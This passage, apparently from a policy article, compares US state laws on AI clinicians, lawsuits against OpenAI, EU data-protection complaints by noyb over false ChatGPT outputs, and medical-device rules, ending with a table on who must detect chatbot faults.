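American states license doctors and therapists, and some have extended these rules to AI. A California law in force since January 1, 2026, forbids terms in a chatbot's advertising or operation that imply its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI broke both this law and the state's older ban on practicing medicine without a license, and that a court should therefore presume the company was careless unless it proves otherwise.

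The newer law seems a poor fit for his case. His embolism happened in July 2025, more than five months before the law took effect. His lawyers also focus mainly on ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history, not on any claim that he was talking to a doctor. The older ban was in force at the time, but a court would have to decide whether a company practices medicine when its software gives advice.

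Wan's parents don't have the timing problem, because ChatGPT allegedly wrote her plan in January 2026. They too accuse it of effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025, when it prohibited companies from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. It can fine companies up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental or behavioral healthcare, and can fine them up to $15,000.

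Laws against posing as a clinician are relatively easy to enforce, because a regulator can ask a chatbot whether it is a doctor. They can prevent the kind of misplaced trust in invented oncologists that Spain's Maldita.es found on YouTube. But they don't make the advice accurate. A chatbot could state in every reply that it has no medical license and still wrongly tell a patient to take methotrexate every day. Illinois's ban on AI therapy avoids that problem by forbidding the service, but it also prevents any help the service might have given.

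### A right to correct facts about yourself

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data it holds about them. The company must normally respond to a request within a month. Even without a request, it must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate.

In April 2024, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb tested how this applies to chatbots by complaining to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date but could block answers to prompts that included the person's name, which would also block accurate information about them. Google's block on queries about liver tests had the same drawback.

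A second complaint involved a far more damaging error about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, and it mixed this with accurate details about his children and home town. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

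OpenAI had changed the visible answer without showing that it had corrected the underlying data. The new answer may be enough for a user who wants an accurate reply, but it is less reassuring for Holmen, because the model might produce the old story again if the search failed or someone worded the question differently. Harmful medical advice could return in the same way if an operator corrected it only by adding a good web page.

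The right to have personal data corrected doesn't cover most medical errors, because they aren't statements about an identifiable person. "Garlic cures cancer" and "babies can drink water" are false, but neither is personal data, so a parent in Paris can't use the right to make OpenAI correct general advice about infants.

The right to have inaccurate personal data corrected could apply when the error becomes part of a user's record. If ChatGPT saved "takes methotrexate daily" as a memory about an arthritis patient who should take it weekly, the entry would be inaccurate personal data about her health, and she could ask OpenAI to correct it. A false diagnosis stored in her profile might also qualify, though a company could argue that it was an opinion. In both cases she would probably have to notice the mistake first, and correcting her record would not help other patients who had received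 the same advice.

### Who has to notice

The table compares these regimes. The last column is especially important for chatbots, whose users often can't recognize a wrong answer.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty | Remedy | Who must detect the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | A lawsuit over a user's post or its removal | None | Protects the platform from the suit | Nobody |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | A report of illegal content, or a decision to restrict a post | Assess the report, give reasons and hear appeals | Removal or restoration of the post | Usually a user or outside group |
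| Injury lawsuits (US) | Harm from carelessness or a defective product | Take reasonable care, and possibly warn after release | Damages and sometimes court-ordered changes | The injured person or family |
| State laws on AI clinicians | A chatbot poses as a clinician or, in Illinois, provides therapy | Stop doing so | Fines or orders | Regulators and people who complain |
| Medical device rules (US and EU) | A dangerous fault in a device | Report serious incidents and safety corrections | Repair, warning or recall | The maker, helped by reports |
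| Data protection law (EU) | Inaccurate personal data | Correct it | Correction or deletion | Usually the person concerned |

In the EU, medical device makers must actively collect and analyze information about how their products perform in use, and American makers must investigate complaints about possible faults. OpenAI already does some similar monitoring of ChatGPT's health answers, but device law doesn't require this of companies that run general chatbots. Nor does it require them to tell a regulator or the affected users when they find a dangerous answer.
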